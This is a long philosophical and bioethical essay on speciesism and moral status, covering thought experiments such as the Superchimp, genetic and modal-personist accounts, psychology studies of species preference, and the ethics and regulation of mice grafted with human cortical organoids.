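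Christopher Grau, who also defended Williams, disagrees. Grau (2015), in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, argues that a being can be deprived compared with its species or with its own earlier abilities. The Superchimp is deprived only in the second way, while the child is deprived in both, and Grau is inclined to think this makes the child worse off. His reply is good because the example shows only that the species norm is not the sole standard of misfortune, so it could still be one standard among others.

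McMahan's own standard, proposed in 1996, counts a being as badly off if its well-being is low compared with what was possible for it at the height of its capacities, or with what it had the potential at birth to achieve. If two babies will never develop beyond their present state, one because it was born that way and the other because of brain damage, only the second is unfortunate by this standard. McMahan defended this result by imagining that doctors could give only one of them a normal mind. He thought it would seem more important to repair the damaged brain than to enlarge the other, but he admitted that he could not answer every objection. Grau considers it a serious drawback to say that someone born with a severe cognitive disability has suffered no deprivation.

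The blog post *Species and Cognitive Enhancement* (2010) describes Moe, an intelligent monkey, and Hugh, a human with a severe cognitive disability, who have exactly the same thoughts, experiences and feelings. Suppose we could turn just one of them into a rational person. The Species Norm Account gives a reason to choose Hugh, since only he falls below the norm for his species. On McMahan's standard, neither has lost anything, and he accepts that, side effects aside, it would be hard to call such help important for a human but not for an animal with similar capacities. Many people will feel sure that Hugh should be the one. That feeling is the best evidence for the Species Norm Account, though it could also come from loyalty to a fellow human.

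### From misfortune to moral status

Grau points out that misfortune and moral status are separate matters. Someone can think a disabled child has suffered a misfortune relative to other humans without thinking that this is why the child has rights. The Superchimp is a more serious problem for kind-based accounts of status than for the Species Norm Account.

Before its injury, the Superchimp can reason as well as a ten-year-old. If ordinary chimpanzees are not persons, and only members of kinds that normally produce persons have full moral status, then killing the Superchimp would be less serious than killing a child with the same mind. The same would be true of killing Tooley's talking cat. A defender of the view that status follows one's kind should therefore also grant full moral status to any being that is itself a person.

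On this view, the Superchimp has full moral status until its injury. Afterwards it is neither a person nor a member of the right kind, so it loses that status, while a child with the same injury keeps it for life. A keeper who had talked with the Superchimp every day would have trouble believing that the injury had made it permissible to use the animal in medical experiments.

Moral individualists treat the Superchimp and the child alike. Both lose full moral status if only present capacities count, but both keep it if having been a person counts as one of an individual's own features. The latter view protects people who lose their capacities, but not people who never had them.

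### When most chimpanzees are enhanced

McMahan then supposed that the engineered change is heritable. Chimpanzees are endangered, the enhanced ones breed with the rest, and eventually most chimpanzees are enhanced. The species norm has changed, so ordinary chimpanzees are now abnormal and, on the Species Norm Account, unfortunate. McMahan thought this absurd because their lives are no different from before.

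Suppose there are 500 ordinary chimpanzees and 499 enhanced ones. If we line up all 999 by intelligence, the one in the middle is ordinary. If two more enhanced chimpanzees are then born, the one in the middle is enhanced. If the middle animal sets the norm, those two births make the 500 ordinary chimpanzees unfortunate, even though they are healthy.

Grau does not find this odd. He argues that if humans became far more intelligent, a child born with today's normal intelligence would suffer a tragic deprivation. He seems right about misfortune, which often depends on what other people can do. Being unable to read, for example, is a much greater disadvantage where everyone else can.

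But a right not to be killed does not depend on other people in this way. If a kind-based account of status takes its norm from the middle animal, the two births would give all 500 ordinary chimpanzees full moral status. A researcher with a good enough reason to kill one of them before the births would be committing something like murder by killing it afterwards, although the animal had not changed and might never meet the newborns. Conversely, if an inherited disease left most humans without the capacities of persons, people with severe cognitive disabilities would lose the protection that the account was supposed to give them.

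One reply is that the enhanced chimpanzees would be a new species with its own norm. McMahan answers that if a large heritable improvement can create a new species, an equally large heritable decline should too. People with severe inherited cognitive disabilities would then belong to a non-human species. Also, since the enhanced chimpanzees breed with the others, they are all one species under the biological species concept. Grau replies that the kinds people care about need not be biological species, so we could think of the future humans as "Superhumans" and of the child as an old-fashioned human. That may be right, but anyone defending a theory of moral status on this basis has to specify which kinds count, and can't choose them because they give the answer people would like.

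A better reply distinguishes a species' norm from its average. Most sea turtles die young, but no biologist would call early death normal development for a sea turtle. Similarly, learning to reason could remain part of normal human development even if a disease had made it rare. This reply handles sudden changes in numbers, including the two births and the disease, but it handles slow changes less well. After thousands of generations in which chimpanzees grew up able to reason, reasoning would be part of their normal development, as it became part of ours. An ordinary chimpanzee born then would have full moral status because of what had happened to other chimpanzees. To avoid this result, a defender would have to claim that species have unchanging natures, and evolution gives no reason to believe that they do.

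The objection therefore succeeds against any account that bases status on a changeable norm. It does not apply to Setiya's claim that being human matters in itself, because that claim does not rely on norms. However, he has to explain why this biological fact matters when others do not.

### Genes for moral agency

Liao's account handles the Superchimp much better. If the engineered genes are enough to produce a moral agent, the Superchimp has rights, and it keeps them after the brain damage because the genes are still there. A child with the same injury keeps its rights for the same reason. The births of other individuals do not affect these rights. The account is structurally a form of moral individualism, though it bases rights on an unusual feature, having the genes needed to produce a moral agent.

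Grau (2010), in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account*, attacks that choice with a story about Betsy, a child who is conscious but can never become a moral agent because a parent was exposed to radiation. Doctors tell her parents that the damage blocks the development of moral agency but has spared the genes for it, so on Liao's account she has rights. Months later the doctors say they mixed up the test results. Betsy is missing one of the crucial genes, so on the same account she may have no rights after all, even though her mind and prospects are exactly what her parents thought they were.

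Liao had tried to keep such cases rare by distinguishing defects in the genes for a capacity from defects that only interfere with its development. In some genetic disorders, for example, amino acids build up and poison the brain, but an early change of diet lets the child develop normally. Grau replies that not every disorder works like this, and that Liao does not know which genes are the relevant ones. Liao offered his condition as sufficient for having rights, not necessary, so Betsy could have rights on some other basis. But if that basis protected every disabled human, Liao would no longer need to appeal to genes to explain why they have rights.

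Under Liao's account, too many things may also have rights. Liao suggested that if someone put the genes for moral agency into a cabbage, the result might no longer be a cabbage and might have rights. Grau imagines that this cabbage is then damaged so badly that it can never think or feel. It still has the genes, as a baby with anencephaly does. Liao thinks we should rescue a human before a turtle because only the human has rights, and by the same reasoning we should rescue the cabbage before the turtle, or before a gorilla. Because Liao also accepts a physical equivalent of the genes, Grau can make the same argument about a broken lawnmower with the right hardware and software.

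Grau's more general objection is that genes for moral agency seem valuable because of what they normally produce. Liao accepts hardware in their place, which suggests that what the genes do matters more than what they are. If the genes can never produce moral agency in a particular child, it is hard to see why having them should give her rights that Betsy lacks. In *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*, Liao (2012) argued that Grau's objections fail, including the one about value, and criticised the speciesism that Grau prefers. But the story of Betsy remains a serious problem for Liao's account, because her parents have no reason to care which gene is missing.

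### Beings that could have been persons

Kagan came to modal personism through doubts about Singer's case against speciesism, which is that we should give like interests equal consideration, whoever has them. Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, an article that borrows Kagan's title, sets out Kagan's objection as a dilemma. If interests are "alike" when they matter equally to the well-being of those who have them, the principle conflicts with common beliefs, such as the belief that an innocent prisoner's misery matters more than a guilty one's. If interests are "alike" when they are similar in every morally relevant way, nobody could reject the principle, but it leaves open whether species is morally relevant.

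Singer chose the first meaning and replied that punishing the guilty protects future victims, whose interests also count. Jaquet observes that this explains why we should punish people but not why their suffering would matter less, which was Kagan's point.

Jaquet still thinks speciesism is wrong but offers a different argument, that we should give equal weight to the equal interests of beings that differ only in *merely biological* properties. These are features of the body that imply nothing about the mind, such as skin colour. Being human is also merely biological, because some humans have minds no more complex than those of other animals. This is compatible with parents putting their own children first, because that permission apparently depends on the relationship and not the genes. A parent with one biological and one adopted child would do wrong to favour the first for biological reasons.

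This argument works well against the claim that species matters in itself. It is also a problem for Liao's view, since genes that will never produce a mind are hard to distinguish morally from other facts about a body. Kagan can avoid it because his view refers to the mind a being could have had.

DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, compares narrowly missing personhood to missing a field goal in American football. If the ball bounces off the post, the fans regret it more than a hopeless attempt, but the team still gets no points. In the same way, people may regret that someone narrowly missed becoming a person without thinking that this raises the individual's moral status. The comparison applies directly to Kagan's proposal, since he had suggested that the rational amount of regret depends on how close a good came to happening. He had no developed explanation of why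 a near miss should affect moral status as well as regret.

DeGrazia also imagines a mouse that loses the use of its higher brain before birth and never feels anything. If beings that could have been persons have some of a person's status, by the same logic this mouse should have some of the status of a mouse that can feel. But it has no pain or pleasure for anyone to take into account.

The cause of a disability raises a further difficulty. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, describes Grace and Jane, who have the same capacities and are neither rational nor self-aware. Grace's disability arose from a problem in her embryonic development, while Jane's is genetic. If Jane could not have existed with different genes, only Grace could have been a person, so on Kagan's account Grace's interests count for more. Kagan says he has this intuition but sees that others may not.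 Jaquet has found nobody else who shares it. Grace's and Jane's lives differ no more than those of the two possible Betsys, so Kagan's account fails here for the same reason as Liao's.

McMahan doubts that even Grace could have been a person. In *On 'Modal Personism'*, his reply to Kagan, he argues that each of us is essentially a conscious being, not a human organism. He thinks that in most cases of severe disability, the damage comes before the organism is conscious. If that organism had been healthy, it would have given rise to somebody else. Modal persons would therefore be rare, and Kagan's view would protect few of the people it was meant to protect. McMahan admits that his view of identity is controversial, so this objection will persuade only those who share it.

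McMahan's next objection does not depend on that view. Kagan's definition covers beings that could have been persons but can no longer become persons. A healthy newborn can still become one, so it is not a modal person, while a baby with anencephaly is. Nobody believes that the second baby has the higher status. Kagan had allowed that the definition might be widened to include potential persons, and that being closer to personhood might raise a being's status. But then a fetus late in pregnancy could have a higher status than a severely disabled adult, because it is close to becoming a person. Late abortion might then be worse than killing the adult, which McMahan thinks most people would reject.

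The wider definition also covers other animals. McMahan imagines a gene sequence that makes new tissue grow in a dog's brain until, after several years, the dog is a person. Someone could object that the person would be a different individual from the dog. DeGrazia answers that if no person could once have been a non-person, then you were never a newborn baby. He argues that once the technique existed, every ordinary dog would be a being that could have been a person. The dog would need outside help, while a baby mostly develops by itself, but McMahan considers this only a difference of degree.

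Jaquet moves the case to fish in the year 2040, when a therapy that can turn fish into persons has proved safe but doctors use it only on humans. All the fish in the sea could then have been persons, but nobody would think that their interests had become more important. As with the 500 ordinary chimpanzees, the change in status comes from outside, though its cause is a laboratory rather than a change in the population. Kagan can reply that a fish would be a very distant modal person and would gain very little status. This reply reduces the problem but does not explain why the fish should gain any status.

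McMahan had considered a similar idea in 1996, that a being is unfortunate if it could have been born with much higher capacities. He rejected it because it treated disabilities differently according to their causes, and because the possibility of genetic enhancement would make every animal unfortunate, including all of us, since we could have been cleverer.

Smolkin (2017), in *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism*, defends the version of modal personism he considers best but raises problems for it that he finds harder to answer. Roberts (2018), in *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism*, doubts that anyone can explain why modal personhood matters without simply appealing to intuition. Kagan later argued that a harm to a typical human is worse than an equally severe harm to a lower animal. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, disputes that the thought experiments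 Kagan relies on support this.

### What people believe about species and minds

Kagan also concluded that most people are modal personists and not speciesists. He argued that when Lex Luthor tries to kill Superman with kryptonite, nobody except Luthor thinks Superman's death would matter less because he is not human. Psychologists have tested whether species or mental capacity explains people's choices.

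Almost all humans have more advanced minds than almost all animals, so someone who saves a human rather than an animal from a fire might be responding to the human's species or to their mind. An earlier article, *The moral standing of animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2019), reported that people value some species less than others even after the researchers account for beliefs about the animals' intelligence and sentience. For *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues told participants how advanced each individual's mind was and asked whom to help. They ran six studies with 2,217 people in all.

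For the first study, the researchers recruited 296 Americans online and excluded 46 who failed checks on attention or understanding, leaving 250. Participants read about research on chimpanzees' mental abilities and the possibility of training chimpanzees to do more. They then chose between humans and chimpanzees in several dilemmas with different levels of mental capacity, including some in which a chimpanzee had the same mental capacity as a mentally impaired human. Another study used aliens so that the researchers could also vary what was normal for a species.

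Most participants put the human first even when the other individual had an equal or more advanced mind. They also did so when the researchers varied the capacities typical of the species, so a kind-based account does not explain the preference either. Other things being equal, participants still favoured the individual with the more advanced mind, and they gave mental capacity more weight for animals than for humans.

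Jaquet reports figures from two of the dilemmas. When the choice was between a human and an "Atlan", an alien with a human-like mind, about a third of participants said they would toss a coin, and over half would save the human. When the alternative was a member of a newly discovered ape species with similar abilities, 85 per cent would save the human. If people cared only about minds, they should have tossed a coin in both dilemmas. Caring only about whether someone was human wouldn't explain why the ape did worse than the alien. Perhaps people put the ape in the same category as the animals they already rank below themselves.

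Jaquet takes these results as evidence that most people are speciesists. The results do show favouritism, but someone can rescue his own side first, like the man on the pier, without thinking that the others have a lower moral status. Cushing's students could likewise have rescued a human before E.T. without contradicting themselves. The researchers found that many participants thought everyone should put their own species first, aliens included, which sounds more like loyalty than a belief in human superiority. Others treated humans as more valuable in an absolute sense. Kagan had denied that people are speciesists in either way, so the results count against him, though they do little to undermine his remark about Superman.

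Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, asked 622 participants, adults and children aged five to nine, whether they would save humans or various numbers of dogs or pigs. Almost all the adults would save one human over 100 dogs or pigs. Many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a human's. They cared less about pigs, but most would still save ten pigs over one human.

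The children might have cared less about species, or less about the difference between human and animal minds. *Becoming speciesist*, by Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, varied species and cognitive capacity separately in two experiments. Children and adults in the United States and Spain chose between individuals who were human or monkey and had higher or lower cognitive capacities. In both countries, children were less likely than adults to put humans first, whatever the individuals' capacities. Participants also tended to favour higher capacities whatever the species, though children did so less consistently. The preference for humans as such therefore seems to be stronger in adults, at least in these two countries. Such an experiment cannot show whether adults have learned a moral truth or acquired a prejudice.

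### Which kind does a hybrid belong to?

The participants in these studies always knew who was human. The philosopher Travis Timmerman argued that people would give up the belief that all humans outrank all other beings if they considered cases where it is unclear who is human. Jaquet describes two of Timmerman's examples. Anomaly has human parents and looks human, but a mutation has altered her DNA so much that she could never have children with a human. Her mind will never develop beyond a dog's. Irene is a human with a similar disability, and Dr Moreau gives her a drug that makes her look exactly like a dog without changing her DNA. If genes determine species, Anomaly is not human, and if visible traits do, Irene is not. Anyone who ranks all humans above all non-humans must then rank one of them below other disabled people, which seems absurd.

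Jaquet predicts that most people would insist that Anomaly and Irene are both human and reject any definition that excludes them. There is some biological support for this position. On the lineage view, both are human because their parents are. Timmerman leaves this view out by offering only a choice between genes and visible traits.

Descent gives no such answer for a hybrid. Suppose Ivanov had bred a human–chimpanzee hybrid that, as an adult, could reason about as well as a toddler. If it is human, it has a severe cognitive disability and, on a kind-based account, full moral status. If it is a chimpanzee, it may be normal or even gifted, and has a chimpanzee's status. If it is the only member of its own kind, it sets the norm for that kind and cannot fall short of it. The same question arises over whether a mule's sterility is a defect, since sterility is normal for a mule but not for a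 horse. Nothing important depends on the answer for mules, but the hybrid's protection against being killed would, and a taxonomist's executive decision, as Zachos called it, is a poor basis for deciding that.

A defender could decide that one human parent is enough for full moral status. But if the hybrid were fertile and its descendants kept breeding with chimpanzees, its children would have a quarter human ancestry, its grandchildren an eighth, and the ninth generation 1/1,024, or about 0.1 per cent. If one human ancestor is always enough, an animal that nobody could tell from a chimpanzee would have full moral status while an ordinary chimpanzee did not. Any cut-off along the way would separate a parent from its child, as in Dawkins's chain of mothers.

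Liao would need to know only whether the hybrid's genes could produce a moral agent, not what species it is. This is at least a question about the hybrid itself. But nobody has a list of the genes involved, and a hybrid would have one set of chromosomes from each parent, so it might have some of the relevant human genes and lack others. If the genetic basis for moral agency can be partial, Liao needs to say how much of it is enough, and a hybrid just below that threshold would be in Betsy's position.

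Kagan's question is whether this hybrid could have been a person. He can usually answer that by looking at typical members of the species, but a single hybrid has none. If its genes are essential to it, asking what it would have been like with two human parents doesn't help either, because that would have been a different individual. Raising more hybrids might be the only way to find out what they can become, but some could turn out badly.

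A moral individualist would examine the hybrid's own mind and would not have to classify the hybrid. If it thinks and feels like a toddler, its present capacities give it the same claim as any other being with such a mind. By the same reasoning, an adult human whose lifelong disability leaves them with a similar mind has no stronger claim than the hybrid, which is the conclusion that Liao, Kagan and the defenders of kinds all tried to avoid.

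## Animals with human cells in their brains, from 2003

Biologists have been putting human cells into animals' brains for more than twenty years. The resulting animals are chimeras, not hybrids like the one Ivanov wanted, which nobody has bred. When Robert and Baylis published their article on crossing species boundaries in 2003, a Harvard group had transplanted human neural stem cells, which can grow into the different cells of the nervous system, into the forebrain of a developing bonnet monkey. Irving Weissman's group at Stanford had made a mouse with human stem cells in its brain.

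The researchers wanted to watch human cells develop in a living body, which they could not ethically do in human embryos. There was some reason to think the cells' location mattered. Other biologists had moved part of the neural tube, the embryonic structure that becomes the brain and spinal cord, from a quail embryo into a chick embryo. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the chick then made calls typical of a quail.

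### The moral confusion argument

Robert and Baylis noticed that nobody finds mules, geeps or hybrid rhododendrons particularly monstrous. People who object to crossing species boundaries therefore seem to care only about the boundary between humans and other species. Robert and Baylis thought that biology did not support the idea that this boundary is fixed, and they found fault with the other common objections too. They suggested that people's real aim is to avoid moral confusion.

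Most people give a human being full moral status whatever the reason for its birth, even if its parents conceived it to provide bone marrow for a sibling. Their view of what they owe an animal depends much more on why they keep it, so a rabbit may be a pet, a meal or a research subject. A partly human creature would fit neither practice. People would have to explain either why they gave it full moral status but denied that status to a chimpanzee, or why its human part made no difference to its status. Robert and Baylis thought many people would find this threatening enough to want a ban, though they did not claim to have proved that making such creatures is wrong.

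Barash later hoped that a hybrid would cause this upheaval. Whether the upheaval would be good or bad depends on whether people's present habits are worth keeping.

The journal published two dozen replies alongside the article. In *What's Wrong with Confusion?*, the philosopher Hilary Bok argued that being unsure what we owe a creature is uncomfortable but usually a reason to think harder. Andrew Siegel denied that crossing species boundaries has the moral significance people give it. If moral status depends on a being's capacities, a chimera's status is unclear only while its capacities are unknown. Savulescu, who later criticised Williams, argued that making chimeras for good reasons, such as treating disease, might even express our humanity.

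The replies are right that confusion alone is a weak objection. Children of mixed parentage confused the South African courts that had to classify people by race, and the fault lay with the law. A more careful version of the argument is that the belief that all humans are equals took a long time to win wide acceptance, and if people began to grade the moral status of part-human creatures, they might begin to grade humans too, starting with the most disabled. That would be a serious harm, but it is a prediction. Laboratories have kept mice with human brain cells for two decades without any obvious effect of this kind, though this is little evidence against the prediction because those mice looked and behaved like mice.

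The argument requires only that people believe species matters morally, and that something valuable would be lost if they stopped believing this, whether or not the belief is true.

### Unnaturalness, dignity and raised status

A more familiar objection is that making chimeras is unnatural and therefore wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on chimeras distinguishes two versions. In one, unnatural acts are wrong because of their consequences, as when an unnatural diet makes an animal ill. Mixing cells from different species can have bad consequences. For example, a pig virus has infected human cells inside a pig. But this is a reason to control infections, and it doesn't depend on species having moral importance.

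In the other version, crossing the boundary is wrong in itself, so species do have to matter. Its defenders must also explain why it is acceptable to breed mules and do many other unnatural things, such as use computers. Some answer that disgust can reveal a wrong before anyone can explain it. The encyclopedia's entry takes this answer seriously, because most people are certain that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, though philosophers still disagree about why. But almost everyone shares that reaction, whereas plenty of people feel no disgust at a mouse with human neurons. An opponent who can only repeat that the mouse is unnatural gives them no reason to change their minds.

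The borderline-personhood argument concerns the animals that receive the human cells. David DeGrazia argued in 2007 that great apes are close enough to being persons to rule out most or all research of this kind on them. His argument depends on the apes' own minds rather than their species or the added human cells, so it would also forbid equally harmful experiments that used no human cells. It does not help settle whether such research on mice is acceptable.

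In 2005, Phillip Karpowicz, Cynthia Cohen and Derek van der Kooy appealed instead to human dignity. They argued that it would be an affront to dignity to give an animal the mental capacities on which human dignity rests and trap them in a body that could not use them. It would be cruel to deliberately create a mouse that could understand language but never speak. But people with near-total paralysis can also think far more than they can express, and nobody concludes that it would be better for their dignity if they could not think. The wrong in the mouse's case seems to be the frustration and isolation it would suffer, which an intelligent alien could suffer too, so the word "human" in "human dignity" adds little.

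Robert Streiffer's *At the Edge of Humanity* (2005) considers what would follow if human cells gave an animal the capacities of a normal adult human. If moral status depends on capacities, the animal would then have full moral status. Streiffer thought it would be wrong to go on treating it as a laboratory animal, but not wrong in itself to have raised its status. He therefore argued that researchers should not raise an animal's status to this level without reasonable assurance that everyone will respect the new status.

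Such assurance would be hard to get. Researchers use these animals for experiments they are not permitted to do on people. An animal whose mind more closely resembled a human mind would be more useful for studying psychiatric illness, but researchers would also have less right to use it.

Researchers who give an animal new mental abilities are not entitled to ignore the moral claims that come with them. Someone could reply that the animal has no complaint, because it owes its abilities to the experiment and a few months as a thinking being might be better for it than a lifetime as an ordinary mouse. But parents do not acquire a right to experiment on a child by giving it life and a good mind.

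Streiffer's condition does not assume that species matters morally, though someone who thinks that only humans can have full moral status would say that it never applies, even to a mouse that could reason about its future. On any other view, whether it applies depends on how the human cells affect the animal's mind, and experiments can provide evidence about that.

### Early experiments, from glial cells to rats

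Weissman had wanted to go much further than his first mice, and considered making one in which all the brain's neurons were human. He asked the Stanford law professor Hank Greely to examine the ethics. Greely and his colleagues published their advice in 2007 as *Thinking About the Human Neuron Mouse*. They thought the work could be acceptable if it went ahead in stages and researchers watched for human-like brain structures or behaviour, but nobody made the mouse at the time.

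The first clear improvement in an animal's abilities came from human glial cells, which support and regulate neurons and are larger and more complex than those of mice. Han and colleagues (2013) put human glial progenitor cells into the brains of newborn mice. As adults, the mice learned faster than ordinary mice in several tests, including a maze and a test of whether they remembered where an object had been. Mice that received glial cells from other mice did not improve. The experiment showed that human cells can enhance an animal's mental abilities as well as restore missing ones, although learning a maze faster does not make a mouse a person.

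Tan and colleagues (2021) worked with monkey embryos. They injected 25 human stem cells into each of 132 embryos of long-tailed macaques, six days after fertilisation. A day later they found human cells in all 132. After ten days 103 embryos were still developing, and by day 19 only three were alive. The embryos stayed in dishes throughout, so they never had a brain that could feel anything. The experiment worried ethicists because of what could follow it. Stem cells in an early embryo can spread to any organ, and a monkey's brain is much more like ours than a mouse's. (Other scientists have put human genes, rather than cells, into monkeys.)

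Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford used newborn rats instead of embryos. In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids* (Revah, Gore and colleagues, 2022), they transplanted cortical organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown from stem cells, into the part of the rats' brains that handles touch. The grafts grew to take up about a third of the cortex on one side. Some of the human neurons fired when the experimenters moved the rats' whiskers. The group also made the human neurons sensitive to blue light and taught the rats to lick a spout for water when the light activated those neurons. The Transmitter's *Human cortical organoids forge functional circuits in rat brains* reports that the grafts had more mature neurons and more complex circuits than organoids in a dish.

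Each rat still had most of its own cortex, though, and rat neurons mature far faster than human ones. By the time human cells have grown a few millimetres, a rodent's neurons have already made most of the available connections.

### Mice with a human cortex

In a study published in *Nature* on 16 September 2026, Kaganovsky and colleagues, also in Pașca's group, solved this problem by preventing the competing mouse tissue from forming. Cottier explains in *Transplanted human 'mini brains' mesh with mouse minds* that they deleted a gene that mouse embryos need to form the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain, and the hippocampus, which is important for memory. The mice, which biologists call *apallial*, were born with about half the normal brain volume. A few days later, the researchers put four human organoids, each with about 100,000 neurons, into the empty space in each brain. Within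 months the grafts had about four million neurons. The researchers call the result a *xenocortical* mouse, meaning one with a foreign cortex.

The most detailed ethical discussion is *Xenocortical mice* (2026), by the legal scholar Nita Farahany and the neuroscientist Anil Seth. It reports that in seven animals measured three months after the transplant, human grafts made up 91.9 per cent of the cortical tissue by volume. The grafts connected to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and to other regions. Stanford Report's *Researchers create advanced model for studying brain development, disorders* (2026) adds that the connections extended to the spinal cord.

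The graft was far smaller and less organized than a human cortex, which has some 16 billion neurons, about 4,000 times as many. NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) reports that about 14 million mouse neurons were missing, so the human cells replaced fewer than a third of them. The human cells also did not form the neat layers of a normal cortex. Pașca told NPR that they "don't know where up and down really is".

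Waves of electrical activity crossed the whole graft in about a tenth of a second. Farahany and Seth compare these waves to an orchestra tuning up. The activity resembled that in the cortex of a human fetus midway through pregnancy and looked very different from the complex activity of a waking adult mouse.

The grafts also contained cells like von Economo neurons, large spindle-shaped cells that mice do not normally have. Nobody had seen such cells in organoids grown in a dish. Researchers associate von Economo neurons with social and emotional life, but great apes, elephants, whales and some monkeys also have them, so they are not a sign of a specifically human mind. Having a type of cell also does not show that an animal has the experiences that accompany it in other species.

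The researchers compared the behaviour of xenocortical mice with that of apallial mice and ordinary controls:

| Test | Xenocortical mice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering which arm of a Y-shaped maze they had visited | Better than chance | Controls also beat chance; apallial mice did not |
| Linking two stimuli separated by a short gap (trace conditioning) | Impaired | Apallial mice had the same impairment |
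| Time in the centre of a dark chamber | Less than both other groups | Often a sign of anxiety |
| Standing on the hind legs | Less than controls | No less than apallial mice |
| Pulling away from heat or touch | Normal | Similar in all three groups |
| Walking after a period without enough oxygen | Impaired | Neither other group had trouble |

The maze result is the best evidence that the graft did something useful. Pașca told NPR that the grafted mice also interacted better with other mice than the apallial ones did. Doctors are interested in the grafted mice because of the oxygen result. Ordinary mice tolerate low oxygen well, so they are poor models of cerebral palsy, which can follow a shortage of oxygen around birth.

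Other neuroscientists disagreed about how fully the graft had joined the brain. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, Simon Schäfer of the Technical University of Munich said the researchers had documented the connections well but had not proved that the connections worked. Moritz Helmstaedter of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research doubted that anyone could yet tell whether the tissue reproduced properties of a human brain or merely resembled one. If they are right, the graft could have helped in the maze without doing what a cortex normally does. Alysson Muotri, a geneticist at the University of California, San Diego, told Cottier that it was hard to separate the activity of the human neurons from that of the mouse neurons. This is a problem for ethics as well as medicine, because nobody can tell which of the animal's abilities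 or feelings come from the human cells.

### What the mice might feel

Nothing in these results suggests that the mice have human-like abilities, or any ability that ordinary mice lack. Farahany and Seth think xenocortical mice may have no conscious experience, because most current theories tie consciousness in mammals to the cortex, and the cortex of these mice is very immature. They are not certain, since some theories hold that structures deeper in the brain are enough for basic experience, and these mice still have those structures. If such a theory is correct, even an apallial mouse could suffer.

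The researchers ended the experiment when the human cells were 177 days old, or about six months. The organoids were 30 to 60 days old at transplantation, so the cells had spent roughly four to five months in the mice. By one estimate, the earliest plausible start of human consciousness is near the end of the sixth month of pregnancy. Farahany, an unpaid member of the study's external advisory board, told NPR that the team was trying to stop before any markers of consciousness could appear.

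It is hard to know whether they succeeded. Human cells in a mouse are in a different body and receive different signals, so their age in days may be a poor guide. Farahany and Seth note that the thalamus and the graft were substantially connected at three to four months, though the mice lacked other cells that a large-scale network needs. Behaviour does not settle the matter either. Some scientists treat trace conditioning as a sign of consciousness, and the grafted mice failed it. But the apallial mice failed it too, so the grafted mice may have failed only because they had lost their own cortex.

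Farahany also wondered whether an animal that is becoming conscious has interests or rights. Tooley would see nothing seriously wrong in stopping the process before it is complete, as with his injected kitten. Someone who gives weight to potential would be much less comfortable with the cut-off, because it means killing an animal shortly before it might have begun to have new kinds of experience.

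The bioethicist Andrea Lavazza worries more about suffering than about intelligence. In *When sentience becomes a moving target* (2026), Lavazza points out that the experiment alters the structures that may let a mouse feel pain and show it. As the graft matures, the animal might suffer more, or suffer as much as before but lose the usual signs of distress. It might also have unfamiliar experiences that nobody knows how to interpret. All three groups pulled away from heat and touch, but a withdrawal reflex does not show how unpleasant the pain is.

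This seems the most pressing of the ethical worries, because a mouse's pain matters whether or not human neurons help to produce it or make the mouse more human-like. Lavazza wants researchers to reassess the animals repeatedly as the graft develops and to count the harm of creating mice without a cortex. They should also count the harm to littermates that never received a graft, because the team killed most of the pups born with an intact cortex so that they would not compete with the others for food and care.

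### What review committees look at

A committee reviewing such an experiment usually starts with the type of cell and the age of the host. Pluripotent stem cells can become any tissue, so if a researcher injects them into an early embryo, some may end up in the brain or become sperm or eggs. The result is more predictable if the cells have already started to become brain tissue, or if the host is a newborn animal whose organs have formed.

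Where human cells end up in an animal often matters more than how many there are. In 2023 a team in Guangzhou grew early kidneys inside pig embryos, with human cells making up 50 to 60 per cent of the kidneys but very few cells in the brain. A human kidney doesn't make a pig's mind more human, just as a pig's heart valve doesn't make a person's mind more like a pig's. The technique, which disables an organ's development and lets human cells fill the gap, raises much harder issues when the organ is the cortex.

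Some committees have used the share of human cells as a warning sign. In 2019, Japan approved an experiment in which the biologist Hiromitsu Nakauchi's team planned to grow human pancreases in rodents. Japanese newspapers reported that the researchers would suspend the work if human cells exceeded 30 per cent of an animal's brain. Behaviour is the remaining kind of evidence, and the least standardised. According to Farahany and Seth, the US National Academies recommended in 2021 that researchers look for changes in behaviour by comparing altered animals with unaltered ones of the same species. This is sensible for mice because they already have emotions, so fear in a chimeric mouse would not by itself prove anything about its human cells.

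The International Society for Stem Cell Research publishes the international guidelines, which are not legally binding. The 2021 version requires specialised review before researchers transfer an animal embryo containing human stem cells to an animal's womb. It forbids transferring such embryos to a human or great ape, and breeding chimeras with each other if they might carry human sperm or eggs. Under the guidelines, transplants of human cells into animals after birth "will generally be of little concern", but researchers should run pilot studies, collect baseline behavioural data and continue monitoring the animals when the cells go into the brain. A 2025 update left the provisions on transplants unchanged. Farahany and Seth point out that the guidelines do not specify which capacities to measure or which results should stop an experiment.

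The US federal government has controlled this research mainly through funding. In 2009, the National Institutes of Health ruled out funding for putting human pluripotent cells into early primate embryos, and in 2015 it stopped funding similar work on the early embryos of other vertebrates while it reconsidered its policy. These rules did not apply to privately funded research. Some states have gone further. Louisiana makes it a crime to create an animal with "a brain derived wholly or predominately from human neural tissues", and Arizona has a nearly identical law. But both laws exempt transplants into animals that are no longer embryos, so they would permit the creation of the 2026 mice.

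Japan once required researchers to destroy chimeric embryos within 14 days and banned their transfer to a womb. It lifted both restrictions for animal hosts in 2019, subject to approval of each project. China's rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023, require a second, expert review when researchers put human stem cells into an animal embryo or fetus and bring it to birth. The list of research that needs this second review does not include grafts in newborn animals.

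These American, Japanese and Chinese rules, like the international guidelines, concentrate on embryos. The reasoning was that cells added early spread further and less predictably than cells added after birth. The xenocortical mice undermine that reasoning, because they received the human tissue after birth and it still became nearly the whole cortex. A rule based on the share or function of human tissue in a brain would treat that brain the same way regardless of when the cells were added.

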